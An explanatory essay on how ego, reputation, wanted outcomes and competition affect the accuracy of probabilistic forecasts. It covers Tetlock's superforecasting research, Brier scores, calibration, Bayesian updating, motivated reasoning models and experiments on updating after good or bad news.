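# Ego, Personal Investment and Track Records in Forecasting

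## What is at stake for a forecaster, and how accuracy is measured

Forecasting here means assigning probabilities to future events, such as a 70% chance that a government falls before December or a 20% chance of a recession next year. Economists, intelligence analysts, newspaper columnists and hobbyists all make forecasts, and most of them have a personal stake in the result, because they want to be right, to look right, or to see a particular outcome. Psychologists and economists study whether such stakes make predictions more or less accurate. Much of the modern work on this question goes back to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years, then helped to run the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community launched in 2011. The project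 called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters".

The claim under test is that people forecast well when they review their predictions and work out which reasoning held up, and that concern for their own image gets in the way. A well-known version appears in *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, the company Good Judgment's summary of *Superforecasting* (2015) by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. It advises forecasters to own their failures and hold "unflinching postmortems", which are reviews of their reasoning once the outcome is known. It adds that forecasters can learn too much from a failure if their reasoning was basically sound and a small technical slip caused the failure. They should also review their successes, because two errors that cancel out can produce a correct forecast by luck.

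Good Judgment writes in *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* that superforecasters treat their beliefs as provisional judgments, not as markers of identity. Tetlock and Gardner offer a reason this might come easily to them. They suggest that superforecasters "may have a surprising advantage" because, as amateurs, they have "little ego invested in each forecast", unlike career CIA analysts or acclaimed pundits (quoted in a reader's notes on their book, *Original Biopolitics and Bionews post*, 2016).

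The advice about reviewing and the warning about image are usually given together, but either could be true without the other. A vain person might review every miss precisely because misses hurt, while a modest one might never review any. Good Judgment, which sells forecasting training, says the behaviours on its list are "experimentally demonstrated" to raise accuracy, but that claim covers ten pieces of advice, and the one about owning failures needs its own evidence.

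### Four things people mean by ego

Tetlock (2015) argued in *Edge Master Class 2015* that participants in virtually all high-stakes policy debates care less about accuracy than about a mixture of ego defence (protecting positions they took in the past), self-promotion, and loyalty to a community that shares their beliefs. His extreme example was Dick Morris, a Fox News commentator who predicted a surge for Mitt Romney in the 2012 US presidential election. According to Tetlock, Morris later explained that he had known the campaign was falling apart and had wanted to raise his own side's morale.

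If that account is right, Morris stated a forecast he did not believe rather than misjudging anything. A personal stake can change what forecasters believe or only what they say, and a list of published predictions does not show which. Tetlock doubts that introspection can settle the question, since pundits themselves could not report how much of a given forecast was about accuracy and how much was about self-esteem. As a rough test, he suggests that if forecasters' probabilities shift when they enter a tournament that scores them, they were not aiming purely for accuracy before.

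"Ego investment" covers any personal stake in a forecast. There are at least four kinds, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect accuracy in the same way.

Self-image is the most private stake. Take a manager who thinks of herself as a good judge of people and expects a new hire to do well. Nobody else knows about the prediction, so if the hire goes badly, only her opinion of herself is at risk. She can easily protect it by forgetting what she expected or deciding that the job was impossible, and no one will contradict her. But someone who takes pride in judging people well may work harder at it, and may find it more comfortable to notice a mistake when no one is watching.

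How concern for public reputation affects a forecaster depends on what the public rewards. Suppose an estate agent tells the local paper that house prices will fall next year. She has reason to be careful if readers will remember and check, but if they mostly admire firmness, she has reason to repeat the prediction whatever the market does. Tetlock and Gardner stress the second possibility, writing that getting people to commit to a belief in public is a great way to freeze it in place. But in *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) expected that people who know they will soon be scored would justify themselves less and criticise themselves more. Both can be true, because some audiences keep score and others want loyalty, and a forecaster's reputation can be at stake with either.

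The third kind is wanting a certain outcome. A football supporter who gives her own team a 75% chance when the betting odds imply 50% may be showing desirability bias, which means giving an outcome a higher probability because one wants it. But she has also watched every match this season, so her estimate may partly reflect what she knows about the team. When the writer Stewart Brand asked about forecasting things one cares about deeply, Tetlock replied that he had no data bearing directly on the question. He said that caring makes people immerse themselves in the material, but that this doesn't help if they do it only to build a case for one side.

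The fourth stake is the competitive wish to be the most accurate, like that of a colleague who badly wants to win the office sweepstake on the Oscars. It looks the most harmless of the four because it is the only one that accuracy itself satisfies, and superforecasters have it. At the same Edge seminar, another participant said that the pleasure of announcing that you were right would be incentive enough, and Tetlock agreed that superforecasters like to do that: "they're proud." This is compatible with having "little ego invested in each forecast", because a person can care a great deal about their average over two hundred predictions while caring very little about any single one. But if only first place counts, competition can discourage accuracy, because a long shot that beats everyone one time in ten can be worth more to the player than steady, sensible forecasts that always come fourth.

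In practice, these kinds of stake overlap. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked with Tetlock on the project, recalled a tournament question on whether Bashar al-Assad would still be in power in Syria on a given date. As the date approached, forecasters caught themselves hoping that he would last another week, and one worried about losing their moral compass. Their competitive stake had led them to hope for the opposite of what they would otherwise have wanted.

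### Putting a price on a wrong forecast

None of this can be tested unless forecasts are clear enough to be wrong. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* reproduces Tetlock and Gardner's story of a 1951 US intelligence report that described a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the work, had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Such vague wording makes it hard to show that anyone who signed the report was wrong, which is part of its appeal to people with a reputation to keep.

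With numbers, one can keep score. The usual measure comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, take the probability the forecaster stated, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, o is the outcome (1 or 0) and N is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. A 90% forecast that fails costs 0.9² = 0.81, while a 60% forecast that fails costs 0.6² = 0.36.

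| Stated probability | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it does not | Cost if it does not, on the original 0-to-2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last column is included because Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for every possible answer, "rain" and "no rain" alike. With two answers, this doubles every score, so the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1. Some studies still use that scale, as the Good Judgment Project did. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, someone who says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on it. The same person scores 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale.

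Squaring the error penalizes overconfidence heavily. Raising a forecast from 60% to 90% lowers the score by 0.15 if the event happens and raises it by 0.45 if it does not, so 90% gives a better expected score than 60% only when the true chance is above 75%. More generally, if the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) states that the expected score is lowest if and only if the predictions are the true probabilities.

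Brier had this problem in mind when he proposed his score. He complained that weather forecasters under older schemes could end up "playing the system", because working out what would please the scorers was often easier than working out the weather. Under his score, he wrote, anyone who forecast only zeros and ones without the skill to back them would soon find that he was "fooling nobody but himself". A person who cares only about her expected Brier score has no reason to misstate her beliefs. If she believes 70% and says 90%, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%. If she still says 90%, she is doing it for something other than accuracy, such as applause.

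A Brier score on its own does not show whether a forecaster is skilled, because some questions are harder than others and a good (low) score may only reflect easy ones. In Brier's illustration, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Tetlock and Gardner note that a score of 0.2 for weather forecasts looks bad in Phoenix, Arizona, but great in Springfield, Missouri, where the weather is much less predictable.

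### Calibration, resolution and overconfidence

A good Brier score depends on two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Resolution, which some studies call discrimination, is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

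A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without telling you which events are more likely. Suppose Anna answers 50% to every question in a set where half the events happen. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one event from another, and her Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). Collins calls this kind of forecaster the fence sitter in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book on experts. Ben sorts the same questions into two equal piles. He answers 90% for one pile, where nine in ten events happen, and 10% for the other, where one in ten does. He is also perfectly calibrated, and he scores 0.09.

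Van Gelder (2015), in *Brier score composition*, works through an example closer to a real record. Of seven forecasts, three were between 70% and 79%, and all three events happened. The other four were between 60% and 69%, and two of those events happened. Overall, five of the seven events occurred, or 71.4%. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's hit rate and that overall rate, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Here it is 0.061, and higher is better. Calibration is poor in both directions, since the forecaster was underconfident in the 70s and overconfident in the 60s, but with only seven forecasts that could easily be chance. A single failed 90% forecast is even weaker evidence about calibration, because one in ten such forecasts should fail.

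Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than the results justify, such as saying 90% about things that happen 75% of the time, or 10% about things that happen 25% of the time. It can come from vanity, poor feedback or ignorance of how often such things occur. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) lists it among the known errors of judgment alongside hindsight bias, which is remembering an outcome as more predictable than it was. Writing a forecast down beforehand guards against hindsight bias, because without a record an overconfident person can sincerely remember having been cautious.

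Too much caution also worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose Carl sorts the questions exactly as Ben did but says 100% and 0% where Ben says 90% and 10%. Carl is overconfident, and his score is slightly worse than Ben's, 0.10 instead of 0.09. Dora sorts them just as well but says only 60% and 40% because she is afraid of looking foolish, and she scores 0.18. In this example, caution does far more harm than overconfidence, so finding that ego makes people more cautious would not show that ego helps.

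### How far a miss should move a belief

Reviewing a failed prediction is only useful if the reviewer changes her mind by roughly the right amount. Bayesian updating is the standard for that amount. The reviewer compares how well each rival explanation predicted what happened, and shifts her belief towards the one that predicted it better.

An expert might be 70% sure of a theory about some country's politics. If the theory is true, there is an 80% chance that the government will fall this year. If the rival theory is true, the chance is 30%. The government survives the year. In 100 cases with these odds, the expert's theory would be true in 70, and the government would survive in 20% of those, or 14. The rival theory would be true in the other 30, and the government would survive in 70% of those, or 21. The government would therefore survive in 35 cases, and the expert's theory would be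 true in 14 of them, so her confidence should fall from 70% to 40%.

Her confidence in the theory should fall to about 40%, not to zero, so she can still reasonably see some merit in it. If she is still 70% sure, she has ignored the evidence. If she drops to 10% out of contrition, she is just as far from the right answer, and has made the mistake Good Judgment warns about, which is learning too much from failure. Had the government fallen, her confidence should have risen only to about 86%. The miss should change her confidence more than a hit would have because, given what she believed, it was the more surprising result.

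Tetlock compared real experts with this standard when their predictions failed. The comparison requires writing down the 80% and the 30% in advance. Otherwise, an expert who wants to keep her theory can say afterwards that it implied only a 50% chance, not 80%, so her confidence should fall to 62.5% instead of 40%. This correction might be honest, if she chose the 80% carelessly. It might also be a belief-system defence, an argument that protects a theory after a failed prediction. Tetlock and colleagues describe two classic defences, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually.

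### Wanting a conclusion

Motivated reasoning is handling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. *Superforecasting* gives the example of Archie Cochrane, a British doctor who ran a randomised trial comparing hospital cardiac units with care at home. Partway through, he told a group of cardiologists that the hospital patients seemed to be doing slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. They called him unethical and demanded that he stop the trial at once. When he then admitted that he had swapped the results and that home care was slightly ahead, nobody spoke.

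It can be reasonable to treat welcome and unwelcome evidence differently. Slate Star Codex, commenting on the story, points out that it makes sense to trust a sonar scan of Loch Ness that finds no monster and to suspect a hoax if a scan finds one. How closely a person examines a surprising result should depend partly on what she already has good reason to believe. But a doctor who wants the cardiac unit to win will often react the same way as one who has sound reasons to expect it to win.

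## Why personal stakes could distort or sharpen predictions in theory

Psychologists have mostly studied how a personal stake changes what a forecaster believes, while economists have mostly studied how it changes what she announces. Theorists in both fields have found ways a stake could make predictions worse, and some ways it could make them better.

### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

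Much of the later work on wishful thinking starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review by the social psychologist Kunda (1990). She distinguished two goals people can have when they reason. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods most likely to produce it.

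Kunda thought that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want, and accept it only if the case would persuade a neutral observer. The bias lies in how they search for evidence. A student who wants to think she will do well at university remembers her good exam results more readily than her bad ones, and may work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life. Everything she remembers may be true, but she doesn't notice that she could have built an equally good case for failure if she had wanted to believe the opposite.

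If Kunda is right, wishful thinking should do the most harm where the evidence leaves the most room for argument. A football supporter can find plenty of reasons in August to think her team will win the league, but not in May, when it is ten points behind with one match left. Political forecasts several years ahead are more like the August prediction, because the evidence still supports many different conclusions.

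Kunda suggested that a wish might bias a prediction only by setting the question. Someone who hopes the government will fall asks herself "Will it fall?", and people who test an idea tend to look for evidence that fits it, whether or not they care about the answer. If so, asking the opposite question should remove much of the bias. But Kunda also thought a motivated person might keep asking new questions until one led to the answer they wanted, and she did not think the evidence could show how much motivation adds beyond the first question.

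Concern for one's image can also motivate people to be accurate. In the studies Kunda reviewed, researchers encouraged accuracy by telling people that others would evaluate their judgments, or that they would have to justify them. These people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But they had no prior position to defend, and expecting to justify a judgment helped only if they were told to expect it before they saw the evidence. Trying harder also helps only people who know a better method. Tetlock and a colleague found that people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were trying harder to use everything they had.

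### What a flattering belief is worth

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue in *Mindful Economics* that people can want to hold false beliefs, even though these lead to bad decisions, because beliefs have other benefits. Some are pleasant, such as the belief that one is clever or that one's illness is not serious. Confidence also helps people start difficult projects and keep going, and people who are convinced of their own talent find it easier to convince others.

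In their model, a person receives good or bad news, later acts on what she remembers of it, and finds out the truth at the end. If she plays down bad news, she enjoys comfort or extra motivation in the meantime but suffers the consequences when her mistakes come to light. How much she plays it down should therefore depend on how serious those consequences are. A bookmaker who misjudges an election because he likes one of the candidates loses money that night, while a columnist who makes the same mistake may lose nothing. On this view, keeping score should reduce bias simply by making its consequences worse for the forecaster.

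People can sometimes benefit from a modest view of their own ability. Bénabou and Tirole point out that when effort can make up for a lack of talent, a student may work harder if she tells herself that the last exam was easy and the next one won't be. A competitive forecaster might have the same reason to put her last success down to luck. Good Judgment advises forecasters to consider a similar explanation.

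Intelligence does not protect people either. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which the most analytical participants made fewer self-serving errors on politically neutral questions but more on subjects such as gun control. They also give a reason why both honesty and self-deception can become settled habits. A person who knows that she filters out bad news will discount her own optimism, so filtering out a little more does her limited harm. Someone who is usually honest with herself believes her own good news and acts on it boldly, so a single act of denial could do her great harm.

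### Adding the wish to Bayes' rule

The economist Michael Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, puts a directional goal into a formula. He wrote it for people judging whether a news source is truthful, but it works for any claim that is either true or false. It uses log-odds, also called the logit: the natural logarithm of the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. On this scale 50% is zero, and evidence can simply be added up:

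logit P(T | x) = logit P(T) + log [P(x | T) / P(x | F)] + φ × [m(T) − m(F)]

T means that the claim is true, F that it is false, and x is the news. The left-hand side is the person's belief after the news. The first two terms on the right are ordinary Bayesian updating, and the last is what the wish adds. For example, the expert from the previous section was 70% sure of a theory that gave the government only a 20% chance of surviving the year. The rival theory gave it a 70% chance, and the government survived.

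| Term | Meaning | The expert's value |
|---|---|---|
| logit P(T) | Belief before the news | 0.85, or 70% |
| log [P(x given T) / P(x given F)] | How strongly the news favours the claim | −1.25, from 20% against 70% |
| φ | Susceptibility: how far wishes affect her reasoning (zero for a Bayesian) | 0.4 |
| m(T) − m(F) | How much more she wants the claim to be true than false | 2 |

Without the last term, her log-odds fall to about −0.4, or 40%, as Bayes' rule requires. The wish adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, raising them to about 0.4, or 60%. She has revised her estimate in the right direction, but only by about a third of the right amount, and she may well feel that she has been fair. The result depends only on the product of φ and the difference in m, so we can't tell from her 60% whether she is very prone to wishful thinking or just cares a lot about this theory.

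The same wish matters less when the evidence is overwhelming. If the government's survival had been 100 times more likely under the rival theory, Bayes' rule would have lowered her confidence to about 2%, and the wish would have raised it only to about 5%. This is roughly Kunda's point that people can't believe whatever they want, although the formula doesn't account for whether they can find a justification.

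A wish can distort a forecast much more if it enters with every piece of news than if it enters only once. Thaler adds it when news arrives, while another economist, Guy Mayraz, puts it into the starting belief. If a forecaster starts at 50% and her wish adds 0.1 to her log-odds with each of ten uninformative pieces of news, she ends up at 73%. If wishes work this way, people who follow the news closely and update often are more exposed to them than people who make one forecast and leave it.

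In the formula, a wish can only distort a prediction. A stake might also make someone read more, which would give them better news or a better estimate of what the news implies, but the formula takes both as given. It also doesn't specify which wishes distort predictions. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2022) separates beliefs that merely make people happier from beliefs that serve their self-image or help them persuade others, and finds distortion only where self-image or politics was involved.

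### Looking consistent

An expert can also understand bad news but refuse to admit it. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, show why this might be rational. In their model, a person must publicly choose between Red and Blue twice, and one colour is right for her. Strong people know which colour that is, while weak people have only hints.

Suppose a weak person first gets a hint that is right 60% of the time. It points to Red, so she chooses Red. Then she gets a better hint, right 80% of the time, which points to Blue. Taking both hints together, Red now has only a 27% chance of being right, and she ought to switch. But strong people never switch, so anyone who does so reveals that she is weak. If she stays with Red, onlookers can't distinguish her from a strong person. She will stay if

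α × β ≥ 1 − 2l

where α is the share of strong people in the population, l is the chance that her first choice is right, and β is how much she minds being thought weak, on a scale where being right is worth 1. With half the population strong and l at 27%, she stays with Red if β is at least 0.91. In other words, she knowingly makes the worse choice if her image matters to her almost as much as being right.

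Falk and Zimmermann add that the onlooker can be the person herself, because people remember what they chose better than their reasons. A later version of the work, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), describes consistency as a sign of skill. But the onlookers in the 2011 model see only whether she switched, and never find out whether Red was right. The model therefore describes many pundits' audiences fairly well, but not a forecasting tournament, where predictions are scored against outcomes.

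Personal stakes can also distort decisions in different ways over time. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates what his own information shows, because able people have better information and act on it more strongly. Later the same wish makes him too reluctant to change his investments in response to new information, because a large change would suggest that he had learned little earlier.

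A change of mind can also be a sign of ability. *Mind Changes in Designing Reporting Systems* (Li, 2003) models an adviser who reports twice to an employer before the employer learns the truth. Suppose a smart adviser's first impression is right 60% of the time and his second 95%, while an average adviser's are right 50% and 60% of the time. The smart adviser's two impressions conflict 41% of the time and the average adviser's 50%, so if everyone reported honestly, consistency would be a weak sign of ability. The average adviser knows this and sometimes repeats his first report to look good. If he hides half of his conflicts, he changes his report only 25% of the time. The smart adviser still changes his 41% of the time, so a changed report is now the better sign of ability.

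Average advisers still repeat themselves. The employer checks the outcome, and an average adviser who changes his mind has a 40% chance of changing it in the wrong direction. He therefore isn't confident enough in his new information to admit the old mistake. One remedy is to ask only for a final report, so that he has no earlier report to be consistent with. But Li shows that the employer may then lose useful information, because the sequence of reports can help her tell good advisers from average ones.

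### Why forecasters herd or exaggerate

Forecasters may also want to be consistent with each other. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published the best-known model of this in 1990. In their model, able forecasters tend to pick up the same clues, while poor ones pick up noise. If the second forecaster to speak contradicts the first, clients will suspect that at least one of them is poor, possibly her. If she agrees and they are both wrong, clients can attribute the error to clues that misled able forecasters. She may therefore repeat the first forecast even when her own evidence goes against it.

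Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found that a forecaster can have a reason to stay close to the conventional view even with no colleagues to copy. Suppose that everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, that her own research points to 4%, and that the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is halfway between them, at 3%. If her clients assume that forecast is honest, they can infer that her research pointed to 4%. At the end of the year, they will judge her research by comparing that 4% with actual growth. Because she expects growth of 3%, she would rather they thought her research had pointed to 3%, so she has to announce 2.5%, halfway between 2% and 3%.

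Clients who understand this will not take her forecast at face value, so she cannot tell them exactly what she knows. In the simplest arrangement that still gives them some information, she reports only whether her research came out above or below 2%. If the conventional view and her research each have a typical error of one percentage point, clients should treat "above" as a forecast of about 2.6%, whether her research pointed to 2.1% or 4%. Her desire to look well informed leaves her forecasts unbiased but removes most of their detail.

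This result depends on the assumption that the forecaster knows no more about her own talent than her clients do. If she knows that she is good, she has a reason to exaggerate instead, since good forecasters trust their own research and move further from the conventional view. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if clients commit in advance to judging her by the size of her error, her best forecast is the honest 3%, even though she is as vain as before. In a laboratory test reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but other parts of their behaviour did not fit it.

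The clients in all these models want the truth, but Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, considers readers who trust welcome news too much. A writer who wants these readers to think she is truthful does best by telling them what they want to hear. When Thaler paid people for seeming truthful, they told more falsehoods. A forecaster with readers like these could become less accurate by trying to protect her reputation for accuracy.

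### When wanting to win helps

A competitive forecaster who wants the lowest possible average Brier score does best in expectation by reporting her true beliefs. If she puts an event at 70%, her expected penalty for saying so is 0.21, and she can lower it only by learning more. If a week's reading would move her to 90% or 10%, her expected penalty would fall to 0.09 in either case. Her wish to win therefore gives her a reason to do the reading and to report honestly what she finds.

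A single prize for the best forecast changes this. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest, with ties shared. If they all say 70%, each has a one in ten chance of the prize. But if one of them says 71%, she wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The others can see this too, so they keep raising their forecasts above each other's until they reach 100%. Once enough of them are there, a forecaster does better by saying 0% and sharing the remaining 30% chance with fewer rivals. The process can settle with seven people at 100% and three at 0%, where each again has a one in ten chance and nobody can improve it by changing their forecast.

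All ten forecasters still believe the probability is 70%, but none of them reports it. Their average Brier penalty is 0.42, twice what it would have been if they had reported honestly. The average of their ten forecasts is still 70%, so a reader who uses only the average is unaffected, but each individual forecast is very bad.

Ottaviani and Sørensen studied large contests in which each forecaster also has private information. Moving slightly away from the honest forecast hardly reduces her chance of being right, but moving away from the conventional view leaves her with fewer rivals if she is. So she gives her own research too much weight. In the growth example, the three incentives give three different forecasts:

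| What the forecaster is trying to do | Weight on her own research | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise her error | 0.50 | 3.0% |
| Impress clients who take her at face value | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Win a large contest with one prize | 0.62 | 3.2% |

Exaggeration in a contest does less damage than it seems to if readers know it is happening. They can work back from 3.2% to the 4% that her research showed, but they can't recover the detail from a forecaster who says only "above 2%". Many real forecasters face several of these pressures at once. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen later combined reputation, competition and outright bias in one model in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (2011).

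The incentives in most forecasting tournaments fall between those of a pure Brier score and those of a single prize. Tournaments average scores over many questions, which makes it hard to win by luck, but they also publish rankings. The incentive to gamble is strongest for a forecaster who is far behind with a few questions left, and very weak for one with a comfortable lead.

### One person's stubbornness and the group

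Some philosophers and psychologists argue that habits that make individuals less accurate can make a group more accurate. Philip Kitcher made this argument about science in 1990. Suppose ten teams would solve a problem 60% of the time if they all used the more promising of two methods. If two teams switched to the other method, the remaining eight might succeed 55% of the time, and the two might add another 15 points. The group does better if it splits up, but if every scientist followed the evidence, nobody would choose the less promising method. Kitcher argued that ambition can produce this split, since a scientist who chooses the less popular method will share the credit with fewer people if it succeeds. The same incentive leads three of the ten forecasters to predict 0%.

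Kevin Zollman reached a related conclusion in 2010 with a mathematical model of scientists who learn from each other's results. If they all share everything and readily change their minds, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better theory before anyone has tested it properly. Scientists who start with extreme beliefs, or who hear about only some of their colleagues' results, keep testing it. But stubbornness helped only if it was temporary. When Zollman combined extreme beliefs with poor communication, the disagreement never ended and the group failed to settle on the truth.

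Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber made a similar argument about conversation in 2011. They think that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others, and that people are much better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own. If so, two biased people who disagree can divide the work, each making the best case for one side, as long as they listen to each other. A person reasoning alone, or a group that agrees from the start, has no one to correct the bias.

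These arguments carry over to forecasting only in part. A scientist who works on an unlikely theory produces evidence that would not otherwise exist. A forecaster can do the same by looking into an unlikely outcome, without overstating its probability. She can spend a month on the case for a recession and still say 15%. If she says 60%, she worsens her own score, and the group gains only if someone else errs the other way or knows how to correct for her. The case for personal stakes is stronger for motivation than for belief, because people may need pride to spend a month on a view they think is probably wrong.

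### Bias or a different starting point

Some of what looks like wishful thinking may be sound reasoning from different beliefs. Kunda reported that critics in the 1970s had explained all the evidence for motivated reasoning this way, arguing that people drew flattering conclusions because their earlier experience made those conclusions plausible. She thought that later experiments had answered these critics. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have since raised the same objection about politics, where people usually already believe what they want to be true. Thaler lists them among the researchers who think that motives matter much less than lazy thinking or ordinary slowness to update beliefs.

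People can disagree sharply about whether a source is reliable, in a split that may well follow party lines, without reasoning badly or wishing for a particular answer. Suppose Alice and Brian hear a report that crime has fallen, from a source they know is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. Alice was already 80% sure that crime had fallen, so by Bayes' rule she should now be 80% sure that the source is always right. Brian was only 30% sure that crime had fallen, so he should be 30% sure that the source is always right.

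Kunda suggested showing the same message to people with opposite goals, but that doesn't solve the problem if they also have opposite beliefs, as Alice and Brian do. Thaler instead fits the message to the person. He asks each participant to guess a figure, such as a crime rate, so that she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below her guess. Then he tells her that it is above her guess, or that it is below, without saying whether the message comes from the source that is always right or the one that is always wrong. Because she considered both answers equally likely, she learns nothing about the source from the message. The evidence term in the formula is zero, and a Bayesian stays at 50%. If she moves to 55% when the message suits her party and 45% when it doesn't, prior beliefs can't explain the difference.

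People in Thaler's experiments did show a moderate bias towards their own party. The design depends on participants giving an honest midpoint, and it detects only bias that occurs when the news arrives. Alice's 80% might itself be the result of years of believing whatever she preferred, so her forecast could be badly biased even if she updates faultlessly today.

Bénabou and Tirole suggest other signs. One is that most people who are unsure of their abilities read ambiguous feedback as good. This looks more like a wish than an expectation, because someone who simply expects bad news about herself should read it as bad. Another is anger at more data, which a person who only wants to know the truth has no reason to feel.

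For forecasts, an experimenter could also randomly assign who has a reason to want the event to happen. She could ask everyone for a probability, toss a coin for each person to decide whether they will receive £50 if the event happens, then show everyone the same news and ask again. The two groups would start with the same beliefs on average, so if the people with money at stake gave higher probabilities after the news, the money would be the reason. But £50 is a weaker stake than a cause someone has supported for twenty years, so a small effect in this experiment would not show that the supporter's bias is small.

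## Experiments on self-image, public commitment and wanted outcomes

An expert who dismisses a failed prediction may have good reasons, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they do. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls the evidence and can tell everyone exactly how reliable it is, so they can calculate how much each person should change their beliefs. Many of these experiments ask people to judge themselves, since nearly everyone cares whether they are intelligent. Others give people a reason to want a particular outcome, or have them state an answer before they have seen all the evidence.

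### Good and bad news about oneself

In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (Eil and Rao, 2011), students took an IQ test or rated each other's attractiveness after short speed-dating conversations, then estimated their own rank in intelligence or looks within a group of ten. In each of three rounds, the experimenters told students whether they ranked above or below a random member of their group, and the students revised their estimates. They revised roughly as Bayes' rule requires after good news, but after bad news they gave the evidence too little weight and their revisions became hard to predict. In a control task where the ranks meant nothing, students responded to good and bad news in the same way.

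Students who received bad news were also averse to learning more. This resembles the anger at more data that Bénabou and Tirole treat as a sign of motivated belief.

In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) reported a similar experiment with 656 Harvard undergraduates. Each student took an IQ quiz, estimated the probability that she was in the top half, and then received four messages about whether she was, each with a 75% chance of being correct. On average, students changed their estimates only about 35% as much as they should have, and about 15% more after good news than after bad. Both biases shrank when some of them did the same task for a robot's score.

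Students' tendency to react too little to all news was a much larger bias than the difference between their reactions to good and bad news. A student who starts at 50% and gets a message saying she is in the top half should move to 75%, but a typical student would have moved to just under 60%. Her reactions to good and bad news would have differed by only a percentage point or two, though that difference could add up over many messages.

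Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, tested whether such results had anything to do with ego. He asked 326 students at New York University about four events. One was scoring in the top 15% on a maths and English quiz, another was having correctly estimated the temperature on a particular day, and the other two were rolls of dice. For each event, students drew a token from a bag, and half the tokens offered a chance of an extra $80 if the event had happened. Everyone then received three messages about the event, each with a two-thirds chance of being true.

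His estimates imply the following for a student who starts at 50% and receives one message:

| | After "it happened" | After "it did not happen" |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 33% |
| Students with self-image or $80 at stake | 60% | 37% |
| Students with nothing at stake | 60% | 36% |

The students reacted too little to both messages, but they took the negative one more seriously, which is the reverse of what Eil and Rao found. Having something at stake made no detectable difference.

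The dice produced a similar imbalance in updating, even though nobody's self-image depends on dice. Without that result, Coutts might have blamed the ego, because updating was more lopsided among students judging their own quiz results than among the roughly 30% he had asked to judge a stranger's. He found that the order of the messages played a part. Students who had received a run of negative messages gave more weight to the negative ones, and 63% of all messages were negative because most of the events were unlikely.

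These students updated fairly sensibly but were still inaccurate, because their first estimates were far too hopeful. Those estimates averaged 36%, for events that happened about 15% of the time. The average fell to 33.8% after the messages, and would have fallen only to 32.5% if the students had followed Bayes' rule.

Thaler lists three experiments of this type in which people responded more to good news than to bad, and five, including Coutts's, that did not find this. The results may differ partly because some participants expected to find out the truth and others did not. The economist Christoph Drobner reported in 2022 that people who received feedback on an IQ test responded more to good news if they did not expect to learn their actual result, but responded equally to good and bad news if they did. This would fit Bénabou and Tirole's view that people deceive themselves less when their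 mistakes will come to light, and it is encouraging for anyone whose forecasts will be scored.

Thaler's own experiments avoid some of these problems by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. In the version with 1,521 Americans, people thought a message was 8.5 percentage points more likely to be true if it said they had done better, rather than worse, than they had guessed. The difference was 5.3 points for news that suited their political party. It was −0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.7, for news that was merely good, such as a higher survival rate for children with leukaemia, so even a modest effect of such news is unlikely.

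The estimate for performance is much less precise (standard error 2.7 points) because it rests on a single question at the end of the experiment. In an earlier analysis of the same data, most of the effect came from people who had already overrated themselves. They favored flattering news by 11.8 points, while people who had underrated themselves favored it by only 3.1 points, which could be chance.

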